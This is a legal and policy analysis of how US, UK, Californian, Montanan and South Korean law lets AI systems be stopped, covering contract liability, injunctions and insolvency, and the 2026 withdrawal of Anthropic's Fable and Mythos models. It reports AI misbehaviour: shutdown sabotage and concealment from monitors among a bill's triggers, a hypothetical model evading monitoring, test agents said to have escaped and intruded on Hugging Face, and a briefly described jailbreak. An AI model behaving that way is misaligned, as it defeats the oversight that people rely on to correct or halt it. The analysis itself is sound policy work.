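The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create a power specifically for stopping AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced it with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

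The bill covers companies that offer a powerful AI system to others through a hosted service or programming interface and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million. The bill would not cover the ambulance service, but it might cover the service's provider and a cloud company that resells the model.

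Each company would have to maintain the technical means to stop the model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to impose these requirements by rule within 90 days of enactment. The voluntary standards on how to shut a model down would not be due until 180 days after enactment, so companies might have to build the shutdown mechanism before they had the standards.

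The Secretary could order a stop after any of four kinds of "covered incident", provided it happened outside structured testing:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The model does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
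- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or changing its own safety restrictions.

Three of the four require no injury or damage. The ambulance case resembles the third, because the engineers suspect that the model is hiding its actions from their monitoring. But to issue an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and then determine that an incident "has occurred", so suspicion would not be enough. The bill sets no standard of proof for that decision, and two honest officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same unexplained mismatch in the logs.

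An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a test that leaves out the harm that stopping the model could cause. The duty to consider disruption to critical infrastructure appears in a different subsection, on the rules about technical capability, as does the suggestion that companies be able to move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The Secretary would therefore consider the effects on hospitals and power companies when updating those rules each year, but would have no express duty to do so when ordering a shutdown.

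The bill's list of possible orders is not exhaustive, so the Secretary could still tell the provider to keep a previous version of the model running for emergency services. That would depend on the judgement of the official making the decision and on whether anyone had told the department which customers were emergency services.

After receiving an order, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable. It would also have to preserve the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its operating records, and confirm compliance to the Secretary, who would then check. As far as practicable, it would have to notify operators and users of the order and its possible effects on them. The bill sets no minimum warning period, so the ambulance service might receive the notice after the rankings had stopped.

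The company could petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, even over a weekend, but the petition would not pause the order. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and the petition would be considered refused if the Secretary did not respond. A mistaken order could therefore stay in place for a week before the petition was decided. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill leaves open whether that court could suspend the order while it considered the case.

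Under the bill, only the provider would have the right to ask for an exemption or a delay. An ambulance service, hospital or bank that lost the model would have no such right, although it would know much more than the provider about how the stop was affecting patients or payments.

A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for breaking the bill's other rules. At that rate, a company at the $500 million threshold would lose a year's revenue from its model in 25 days, so companies would have a strong reason to comply with an order before contesting it. The Secretary would consider good faith when setting the amount, and a minor breach corrected within 30 days would not count as a violation.

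The bill would not protect a provider from being sued by customers who lost service because it obeyed an order, and it would not compensate anyone if the order proved mistaken. It has no provision on restarting a service, and it sets neither an expiry date for an order nor the evidence a company would need to have one lifted. Preserving the weights would make a restart technically possible, but the Secretary or a court would decide when it happened.

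No other American law fills this gap. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026), a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, points out that Congress has enacted no legal framework for stopping AI systems, and that the president's June 2026 executive order on advanced AI does not establish who may stop one. Writing in early October, Perez also found that state AI laws required companies to report, assess or disclose risks but gave no one the power to interrupt a running system.

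### Clause 43 and new clause 12 in Britain

Clause 43 of Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated firms for national security purposes. The clause doesn't mention AI, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told the Commons on 16 June 2026 that a direction could require a firm to "cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). He said the power would apply when a compromise of the firm's network and information systems, or the threat of one, created a national security risk.

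Ministers could use this power in response to a threat alone, whereas the American Secretary would have to wait for an incident. But the power covers only regulated firms and the security of their systems. A minister could tell a hospital or data centre to stop using a model, but could direct the model's developer only if the developer was also regulated, for instance as a critical supplier. A model that ranked patients badly without compromising any system would probably fall outside the clause, even if it harmed many patients.

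Narayan described the powers as a backstop and "designed to be proportionate", with regard for the stability of regulated firms. A minister applying that test would have good reason to consider what a hospital would lose if it had to isolate a model overnight. But Narayan did not promise a duty to weigh harm to patients, which is different from concern for a firm's stability.

Parliament may also find it hard to check how ministers use the power. During the committee stage in February, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer asked whether a parliamentary body could examine the directions even when national security required redactions, according to debates published by TheyWorkForYou. UK Parliament's list of amendments for the Lords committee includes changes the government tabled in August to the bill's summary of the power, which would then describe directions as available "in particular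 circumstances involving a risk to national security interests".

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed a more explicit power in new clause 12, listed on the UK Parliament website as *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). The clause, which had Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent sponsors, would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems running in it. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that someone's network or information systems had been compromised, that an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise, and that it posed a catastrophic risk.

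The definition of catastrophic risk included a reasonable likelihood of "large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure or essential services". Shutting down a large data centre could itself cause such disruption. The clause was aimed at AI systems that many people or essential services used, but it did not require the minister to compare the disruption from the AI system with the disruption from the shutdown. The minister would have had to lay a report before Parliament within seven days, but any harm from the shutdown would already have happened by then.

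New clause 12 did more than the American bill to prepare for a shutdown and its aftermath. It would have required data centres to install the equipment needed to carry out a shutdown order, keep a secure line to the minister and run regular emergency exercises. These exercises could reveal which services would fail in a shutdown while there was still time to act. Before resuming operations, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take measures to prevent another. The clause set no timetable for restarting, and every customer in the building might have had to wait, including those whose software had nothing to do with the emergency.

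The clause would also have let the High Court award compensation, but only after the minister had used separate enforcement powers, such as closing premises or switching off systems, against a data centre suspected of breaking the regulations. A data centre that obeyed a shutdown order at once would not have faced those powers, so it would have had no claim under the clause. It could have challenged the order through ordinary judicial review, where damages are rare. Only the "operator or provider" could have applied, with "operator" here apparently meaning whoever runs the data centre, so a hospital that lost its software could not have done so.

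In the June debate, Narayan said the government recognised Sobel's concerns, but pointed to clause 43 instead and agreed to a meeting. The Commons did not vote on new clause 12. It rejected three other amendments and passed the bill at third reading without a division, according to MP Valerie Vaz's summary of the bill's remaining stages.

The idea came back in the autumn. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported on 4 September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. Three days later, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported that members of the House of Lords wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. By 11 September the government had rejected an emergency kill switch, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's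 *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The government argued that blocking a model inside Britain would do little if the same system remained available or was developed elsewhere.

That argument works for a model that could attack Britain from abroad, but it is much weaker for a model used by a British ambulance service, where the danger comes from local use and ends when the service stops using the model.

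In October Narayan announced a specialist capability for responding to major incidents involving AI agents. It may help ministers decide when to use clause 43, but it gives them no new authority to halt a model. According to Smith, the amendment the government tabled that month concerns inspecting and testing AI suppliers and is not a later version of Sobel's clause.

### California, Montana and South Korea

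In 2024, California came close to enacting a law that addressed both shutdown and continuity of service. SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to build in the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" before they began training. This meant halting the model's training and stopping every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to "take into account, as appropriate," the risk that a shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure".

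The words "as appropriate" left most of the judgement to the developer, and the bill did not specify how a developer would learn which power companies or hospitals relied on its model. Still, the bill put the duty on the developer, which would operate the switch, and required it to publish a safety plan describing the conditions for using it. Power companies and hospitals could have read the plan and prepared. No official could have ordered a shutdown directly, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction.

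Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, not that it included a shutdown clause. California's later law on the largest models, SB 53, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It does not require them to be able to shut a model down, or to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, as SB 1047 would have.

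Montana's Right to Compute Act, as introduced in 2025, aimed mainly to limit regulation, but it also contained one of the most detailed provisions anywhere for shutting down AI. The provision covered operators of critical infrastructure controlled wholly or partly by an AI system. It would have required them to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. They would also have had to consider the disruption to the infrastructure when shutting the system down, and to review and test a fallback plan every year for running the facility without AI.

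Legislators replaced all of this before the bill became law. The enacted text requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system, and to consider a recognised standard, such as the framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, when doing so. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal rules is sufficient. A careful operator might well include a shutdown procedure and a fallback in its policy, but the law requires neither.

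The rest of the Montana act makes it harder for officials to stop an AI service. State and local governments may restrict the lawful private use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Protecting public safety could satisfy that test, but an official who wanted to halt a model quickly, on incomplete evidence, would have to expect a challenge over whether the restriction was necessary and narrowly tailored.

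South Korean law currently lets the head of a central government agency request an emergency stop to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, under Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization. The agency can send the request to anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides the service, such as an ambulance service, its AI provider or both. The recipient must comply unless it has a justifiable reason to refuse.

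That exception may be the closest that any stop law now in force comes to a duty to weigh the effects of a stop. A hospital could argue that switching off a system at once would endanger more patients than leaving it on for another hour. But the recipient must decide under pressure whether its reason is good enough, while the agency need not consider the effects of the stop before requesting it. The trigger is also narrower than in the American bill, so the power would be difficult to use against a model that had concealed its actions but not yet endangered anyone.

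### How common are binding stop duties?

Perez examined forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping an AI system. None fully specified how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they had to preserve, or when the system could run again.

The finding about restart is consistent with the laws described above, but the figure of seven should be interpreted with caution. It depends on which documents the survey includes, since each added voluntary guideline lowers the share of binding ones without making any system harder to stop. A duty to fit a stop button also counts the same as a power to halt a model across a continent. An instrument can also legally require a company to stop a service without protecting anyone who depends on it.

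Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents in which AI caused harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded the reports, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance, and 1,213 incidents remained in the analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents.

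If that is right, a new stop power would do little on its own to stop the AI systems that control pumps, vehicles or power equipment, because there might be no way to carry out a minister's order to halt them. The American bill's requirement that companies build and maintain a switch would then matter more than the Secretary's power to order its use.

The incident data are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The 80% figure probably overstates how often people fail to intervene, because a system that someone stopped in time may never have caused a reportable harm. Judging whether a stop was possible also means reconstructing events from reports written for other purposes, and two language models can both get this wrong even when they agree.

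The survey also leaves out general laws that officials can use against AI. The US government's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 was an export-control measure, as Perez notes, and did not depend on any AI statute. A few weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security staff and software stopped the intrusion without an order from anyone, and before the company knew where it came from.

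## What happens legally when a provider suspends an AI service others depend on?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They were the same model, but Fable was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from both, and Anthropic withdrew both for all users. This is probably the best-documented case of a provider suspending a widely used AI model at short notice, but it left most of the legal questions untested because Anthropic was obeying an order and few essential services had come to rely on the model.

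### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The dispute began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon gave officials a report on the evening of Thursday 11 June on how its researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21 p.m., and less than five hours later, by about 10 p.m., customers had lost access to Fable with almost no warning.

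A provider that takes down a model because an official asks, without a binding order, has made its own decision and must justify it under its contracts. If Anthropic had complied with the phone call at 2:30 p.m., it would have had a weaker justification to give its customers than it had that evening, after the letter. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. But the directive is unpublished and, as Perez notes, its legal basis is unstated. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

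The government cited national security. Officials also reportedly worried about unauthorised Chinese access, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of bypassing a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to follow a clear statutory process. Officials blamed the company, and one source told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model.

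Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could reproduce the one working exploit in Amazon's report. The company had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist with whom Anthropic shared the report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of line with the findings. However, Anthropic had itself described models of this class as unusually dangerous, which Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) points out is in tension with the company's claim that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

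Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back worldwide the next day on Anthropic's own platforms, with the big cloud companies to follow. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had by then trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. Commerce Department researchers had tested the filter. Anthropic also promised the government early access to its most advanced models, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

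Perez sees this as a structured reopening conditioned on evidence, which current stop laws almost entirely neglect. But the conditions came from private negotiations, so another company could not tell from them what evidence would be enough. The conditions also did not obviously address the order's terms. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was unclear what Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out. The company had cut off all users because it could not verify nationality in real time, and its announcement mentions no new way to do so. A second, similar order might well cause another complete shutdown.

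Terms.Law's *The AI vendor shutdown problem* counts 19 days without Fable, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* counts 18. After a 19-day outage, the highest availability a service can reach over a full year is

1 − 19/365 = 94.8%,

even if it never fails again. With 18 days the figure is 95.1%. Nineteen days uses up 52 years of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% target. Yet the outage may not have breached many availability promises. Anthropic's standard terms contained no target in 2025, and its other models kept running, so a target measured across a whole platform could have survived the loss of one model.

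### Effects on customers

Developers' automated work froze mid-task, and companies rushed to replace Fable with rivals, including cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 was also available, but Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether internal policies, promises to clients or industry rules required a review before they switched even to that model. Some software adopts a provider's latest model automatically, so a company could have been relying on Fable without choosing it.

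There is little evidence of how the withdrawal affected essential services. The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that evening that British hospitals had been piloting the model, according to CXM's *What Anthropic's Fable and Mythos Drama Really Means for Customer Experience Leaders* (2026), but the quoted post named no hospital and described no harm to patients. Fable had been public for three days, probably too short a time to build a model into patient care. Around 50 organisations had access to Mythos, according to Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, and the infrastructure companies among them lost a tool for finding weaknesses in their own software. The main news reports do not link any attack or service failure to that loss. There might have been more harm to report if Anthropic had withdrawn a model that hospitals had used for years.

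Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), citing Forbes, reported partial refunds for individual subscribers who had upgraded between 9 and 14 June, provided they cancelled by 20 June. According to 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, not everyone received the offer automatically, and many users who had paid $220 could recover only half. Anthropic had originally included Fable in several paid plans until 22 June. Sharma (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff*, reported that when the model returned, the company included it again until 7 July, for up to half of a subscriber's weekly usage limit, and extended this to 12 July after complaints. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, linked a one-time $100 credit later in July to a change in the subscription plans, not to the outage.

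Business customers may have received no compensation. The law firms that wrote about the withdrawal discussed possible customer claims but mentioned no actual ones, though most wrote within weeks, before a dispute would normally reach court. Bristows' *Anthropic suspends access to Fable and Mythos models* explains that most vendors' standard terms leave the whole risk of such an event with the customer. Where the terms mention export controls, they often only require the customer to comply with them.

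### Three ways to suspend the ambulance service's model

In the ambulance case, the provider's engineers suspect the model is evading their monitoring. The legal position depends on who acts on that suspicion.

| Who stops the model | What the provider may breach | What the operator may breach | Best defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider, on its own judgement | Its availability promise | Response-time targets, and its resilience duties if it has no adequate fallback | A suspension clause, or a statutory duty to correct an unsafe product |
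| The operator | Nothing | The same, plus any promise to keep the AI system itself running | Article 26(5) of the AI Act, once it applies |
| An authority, by order | Its availability promise, if the contract makes no exception | The same as when the provider decides | Illegality |

A provider that itself decides to suspend a model would first rely on its suspension clause, but the standard clauses do not plainly cover a company that has lost confidence in its own model. If the clause does not apply, suspending the model breaches any promise to keep it available. A force majeure clause, which excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing, would probably fail as well, because the fault lies in the provider's own product and the model can still answer requests. English law has no general rule that excuses a breach of contract because it was meant to protect other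 people.

A legal duty to stop would be a better defence. Once Article 20 of the AI Act applies, a customer could hardly win damages for a withdrawal that the article required. But the article requires withdrawal only if the provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act. The provider's defence to a contract claim would therefore depend on whether the fault affects the rankings, and its engineers cannot tell that on Friday evening.

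A breach might still cost the provider little, since most standard contracts limit customers to credits and exclude their other losses. But under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a contract to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. A provider might face a negligence claim if it cut off two busy dispatch centres without telling them and a court found that it owed the patients a duty of care. It might also face one if it carelessly left a dangerous model running.

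The ambulance service has its own duties, even though it did not decide to suspend the model. If its nurses can take over the ranking, it has probably taken the proportionate measures that EU law requires. If they can't, it will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss of the model. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a British law firm's article for an industry group, argues that the June shutdown made such a loss a foreseeable risk that regulated organisations must now plan for. That seems right for any organisation that relies on a single hosted model.

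**The operator decides.** Suppose the provider only warns its customers, and the ambulance service's duty manager switches the rankings off. The provider has kept its promise, and the ambulance service will normally have to keep paying. The ambulance service breaches its duty to the public only if callers get worse service. Its legal position would be worse if it had promised the health authority that funds it to keep the AI system itself available. It could not rely on force majeure, because it chose to stop using the system. The operator's duty to suspend use under Article 26(5) would help its case once that duty applies.

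A patient whose condition worsened during the wait might sue. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), the English Court of Appeal held London's ambulance service liable after an ambulance took about 40 minutes to reach a woman having an asthma attack and the service had no good explanation. The court stressed that there had been no shortage of ambulances and no conflict of priorities. A dispatch centre sorting forty calls by hand does have conflicting priorities and can explain why it switched the model off, so a claim against it would be much harder to win unless it had never prepared to work without the model.

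**An authority orders the stop.** The provider has its strongest defence in this case. Anthropic's standard terms, for example, allow it to suspend a service when the law prohibits providing it, and exclude liability for the customer's losses. Without such a clause, English law would still generally excuse a provider whose performance had become illegal under English law.

But the defence covers only what the order prohibits. In June the order covered foreign nationals, yet an American company whose staff were all US citizens also lost Fable. Anthropic could not easily claim that the law prohibited it from serving that customer. However, NEPIC quotes another part of the same clause, which allows suspension when continuing would bring "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". Checking every user's nationality would certainly be expensive, but a customer that offered to prove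 its employees' citizenship could reply that serving it alone would cost very little more. That argument is reasonable, but the exclusion of liability might leave the customer with no damages to collect.

Companies further down the chain have a weaker defence than the provider. A firm that built dispatch software on Fable and sold it to an ambulance service would have received no order itself. Under South African law, an American restriction on a third-party AI provider probably would not automatically count as force majeure, according to Afriwise's *Government Restrictions on access to AI*, which advises companies to name such restrictions expressly in their contracts.

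A foreign government's order can also force a provider to break a contract without excusing it from liability. In 1986 the United States froze Libyan assets, including $131 million that a Libyan bank kept at the London branch of Bankers Trust, a New York bank. The Libyan bank sued, and the High Court in London held that English law governed the account and that the American order did not excuse Bankers Trust from paying. An American AI company could face the same problem if it had promised, under English law, to supply a model from servers in Britain, with no exception for foreign orders. As NEPIC points out, a developer can still switch off a model hosted in Britain from elsewhere, so Washington could punish the company for not doing so, even if an English court could award damages against it for complying.

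### Is a deliberate stop a reportable incident?

A provider's deliberate suspension of a model can probably count as an incident under NIS2, which defines an incident as an event "compromising" the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. A provider might argue that "compromising" covers only events in which something has gone wrong. But the Commission's 2024 rules for cloud and other digital companies exempt scheduled interruptions, and that exemption would be largely unnecessary if deliberate stops never counted.

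The thresholds are harder to apply when one model disappears and the others keep running, as in June. The cloud service is then still partly available, so the rule on total outages of more than 30 minutes may not apply. A second rule covers limited availability that lasts more than an hour and affects over 5% of the service's EU users or over a million of them, whichever is smaller. The recitals treat a service as limited when some of its functions are missing. A large AI company that counts as a cloud provider would therefore probably have to report withdrawing its main model, even if a government ordered it to.

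Hospitals, ambulance services and power companies face a more general test. They must report an incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption to their service or considerable damage to others. An ambulance service would probably not have to report a suspension if its nurses took over smoothly, but it would if it could no longer sort its calls.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, is clearer. It defines an incident as an event "unplanned by the financial entity". Under that definition, a bank has not had an incident if it suspends a model itself, but it may have had one if its supplier suspends the model.

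The AI Act sets a different test, based on harm rather than downtime. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A suspension would rarely count as irreversible, because the provider can end it. If a patient died because hand-sorting was slower, the death could be reportable as an indirect result of the suspension, but only if a deliberate stop counts as an "incident", a term the Act doesn't define. If the model's hidden fault had already injured someone, the provider would have to report that in any case.

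The reporting duties do not require anyone to postpone a stop, since the report comes afterwards, and under NIS2 notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. Under the AI Act, a provider that has reported a serious incident must inform the authorities before altering the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause. Suspending the ambulance model and keeping a copy would therefore be safer than overwriting it with a corrected version.

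### Could a customer get an injunction to keep the service on?

An ambulance service whose AI model was suspended might ask a court to order the provider to restore it. In England, a court deciding whether to grant a temporary order considers whether there is a serious issue to be tried, whether damages would be an adequate remedy, and which side would suffer more if the court turned out to be wrong.

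Customers have sometimes won such orders. In November 1973, during the oil crisis, a supplier tried to end its contract with Sky Petroleum, a company that ran filling stations and had little prospect of finding petrol elsewhere. The High Court ordered the supplier not to withhold petrol. The ambulance service could make a similar argument if no other model could do the job, but it would have to explain why its nurses couldn't, and a better fallback would weaken its case for an injunction.

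A provider's own contract can help a customer seeking an injunction. In *AB v CD* (2014), a company was about to lose its licence to market an internet platform, and the contract barred it from recovering most of the losses it would suffer. The Court of Appeal held that damages might be an inadequate remedy for that reason. A provider that promises only small credits could therefore find it harder to argue that money would be enough.

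That argument only works if the provider has probably broken the contract. In January 2021 Amazon's cloud business suspended Parler, a social network, over violent posts by its users. Parler asked a federal court in Seattle to order Amazon to restore the service. The court refused, partly because the contract let Amazon suspend a customer immediately for certain breaches. It also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured forcing Amazon to host such content. The ambulance service has a better case on the contract, since it has done nothing wrong, but a court would still have to consider the danger.

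English judges are also reluctant to order a company to run a business. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to make a supermarket chain keep a loss-making shop open, partly because the court might have to supervise the shop constantly. Supervising an AI model would be even harder. The Privy Council allowed a Jamaican bank to close the accounts of a suspected fraudulent investment scheme, and advised courts to choose the course likely to cause the "least irremediable prejudice".

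On that approach, a judge who heard credible evidence that a model was evading its monitoring would be very unlikely to order the provider to restore it. The judge might be more willing to order the provider to supply an earlier version that the engineers trusted. The ambulance service would normally also have to promise to compensate the provider if the order later proved wrong, and a public body with a tight budget might hesitate to do that.

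If the provider is obeying an official order, the customer has to challenge the authority that issued it instead. In the United States, export controls are difficult to challenge because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 excludes actions under it from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and arguments that officials exceeded their powers. In the EU, a hospital that wanted to challenge a Commission decision addressed to an AI company would usually have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually. Individual concern would be very hard to prove for a hospital that lost the same model as thousands of others.

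### Insolvency and essential supplies

The UK's insolvency rules restrict suppliers more directly than most contract law does. Section 233 of the Insolvency Act 1986 stops suppliers of gas, electricity, water and communications from making an insolvent customer pay its old bills before they continue supply. Since October 2015 the section has also covered IT supplies, including software, website hosting and "data storage and processing". A hosted model that ranks patients from nurses' notes would fit this list fairly easily, although the list does not mention AI.

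Under section 233A, when a company enters administration, a rescue procedure run by an insolvency practitioner, an essential supplier also cannot use a contract term to stop supply because of the insolvency. It may still stop if the administrator agrees, new bills go unpaid for 28 days, or a court gives permission because continuing would cause the supplier hardship. In 2020 Parliament extended similar limits to most supply contracts.

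None of this usually affects a safety suspension, because the suspension has nothing to do with the customer's finances. But section 233A also removes the supplier's right to terminate a supply over an event that happened before the administration began. Suppose a private ambulance company enters administration on Monday, and the provider wants to terminate the supply because of mismatched logs that its engineers noticed the previous Friday. On a literal reading, the provider has lost any contractual right to do so.

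The provider could reply that a temporary suspension is not a termination, or that a continuing fault gives it a new reason to suspend every day. Both are good arguments, but neither is certain to succeed. The provider could also ask a court for permission, but the test is hardship to the provider, not danger to patients, so it would have to argue that the prospect of injury claims was itself a hardship. An official order to suspend the service would avoid the problem, because the section disables contract terms but not statutory duties.

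American bankruptcy law makes a similar distinction. When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay prevents others from taking control of its property, which generally includes its contract rights, so a provider would be wise to ask the bankruptcy court before cutting off a bankrupt hospital. The stay does not prevent government agencies from enforcing their regulatory powers. The EU's 2019 restructuring directive stops suppliers from withholding essential supplies because of old unpaid debts, and from using contract terms that let them stop supply merely because the customer has entered restructuring. Neither rule is aimed at safety suspensions.

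All of these rules protect insolvent customers. If the AI provider itself went bankrupt, the rules would not require anyone to keep the model running for the ambulance service.

### Which conflicts are true contradictions?

Perfect legal advice would resolve many of the provider's difficulties. The provider would know on Friday evening whether its suspension clause covered a suspected fault, whether it had to report the stop, and whether a customer's administrator could object. Uncertainty about these questions affects a provider most when it acts before any official does. Even with perfect advice, the provider would still face credits, damages and missed response times as penalties. In June the uncertainty was probably greatest for customers whom the order did not require Anthropic to cut off.

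Two true contradictions would also remain. One arises when a government orders a provider to suspend a service that the provider has promised, under another country's law, to continue without exception. The parties can prevent this by agreeing in the contract that the provider may suspend the service whenever a government with power over it orders it to. But a European ministry may refuse that clause if it fears being cut off by an American order.

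The other arises when an operator must suspend a dangerous system under Article 26(5) and has no other way to deliver a service it is legally required to provide. No agreement with the provider can prevent this. The ambulance service can avoid it only by keeping enough nurses on duty who can still rank patients without the model.

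## Do penalties for downtime make operators slower to stop a dangerous system?

Stopping an essential system is expensive, and a penalty for downtime adds to the expense. In theory, an operator facing such a penalty would wait for stronger evidence of danger before stopping the system. That effect is hard to find in the records of real accidents, where missing information explains most of the delays in stopping.

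In its January 2026 evidence to Parliament, PauseAI UK warned that an operator with no fallback has a reason to keep a compromised system running, because shutting it down is certain to cause a blackout, while the harm from leaving it on is uncertain. The group told the committee that this was the bill's most important weakness.

The group's example is the faulty CrowdStrike security update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers and cost the largest American companies an estimated $5 billion or more. The episode shows how much damage the sudden loss of widely used software can do. It provides little evidence about whether operators hesitate to shut a system down, because nobody had to decide whether to switch those computers off.

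PauseAI UK's argument would hold even if no law or contract punished downtime, because a blackout is costly in itself.

### A simple model of when to stop

Suppose an operator wants only to minimise its own expected cost. If it keeps the system running, it expects to lose p × H, where p is the chance that the system is dangerous and H is the harm the operator would bear if it is. If it stops, it loses C, the cost of the interruption, plus F, the penalty for downtime. It therefore stops when

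p × H > C + F,

or, put differently, when p is greater than (C + F) / H.

Take a power company that would lose $500 million if the system proved dangerous and $10 million from an interruption. With no penalty, it stops once it thinks the chance of danger is above 10/500, or 2%. A $15 million penalty raises the threshold to 25/500, or 5%. But much of the harm from a dangerous system may fall on customers, neighbours or other companies. If the power company bears only a fifth of it, H falls to $100 million and both thresholds are five times as high:

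| Share of the harm the operator bears | Threshold with no penalty | Threshold with a $15 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 2% | 5% |
| One fifth | 10% | 25% |

A higher threshold delays a shutdown if evidence arrives gradually. Suppose the engineers start with a 1% suspicion that doubles every 20 minutes. A company that bears all the harm stops after 20 minutes without the penalty and after about 46 minutes with it. If it bears a fifth of the harm, it stops after about 66 minutes without the penalty and 93 with it. The penalty adds about 26 minutes in both cases, but the second company was already much slower even without it.

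The penalty may still be justified, because an interruption also hurts the public. If customers would lose $15 million that the company would otherwise ignore, the penalty makes it take their loss into account. It is then best for society that the company stop the system once the risk of disaster reaches 5%, and the company will do so if it also bears all the harm from a disaster. If it bears the full loss from an outage but only a fifth of the harm from a disaster, it waits until the risk reaches 25%. A legislature could correct this by lowering the penalty for safety stops or by making the company pay for more of the harm it causes.

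A fallback lowers the cost of stopping. Suppose trained staff can take over, so that an interruption costs $2 million and incurs no penalty. The company that bears a fifth of the harm would then stop at 2% instead of 25%. Abolishing the penalty alone would lower its threshold only to 10%. At least with these numbers, PauseAI UK's proposal that operators maintain a degraded mode therefore addresses the larger part of the problem.

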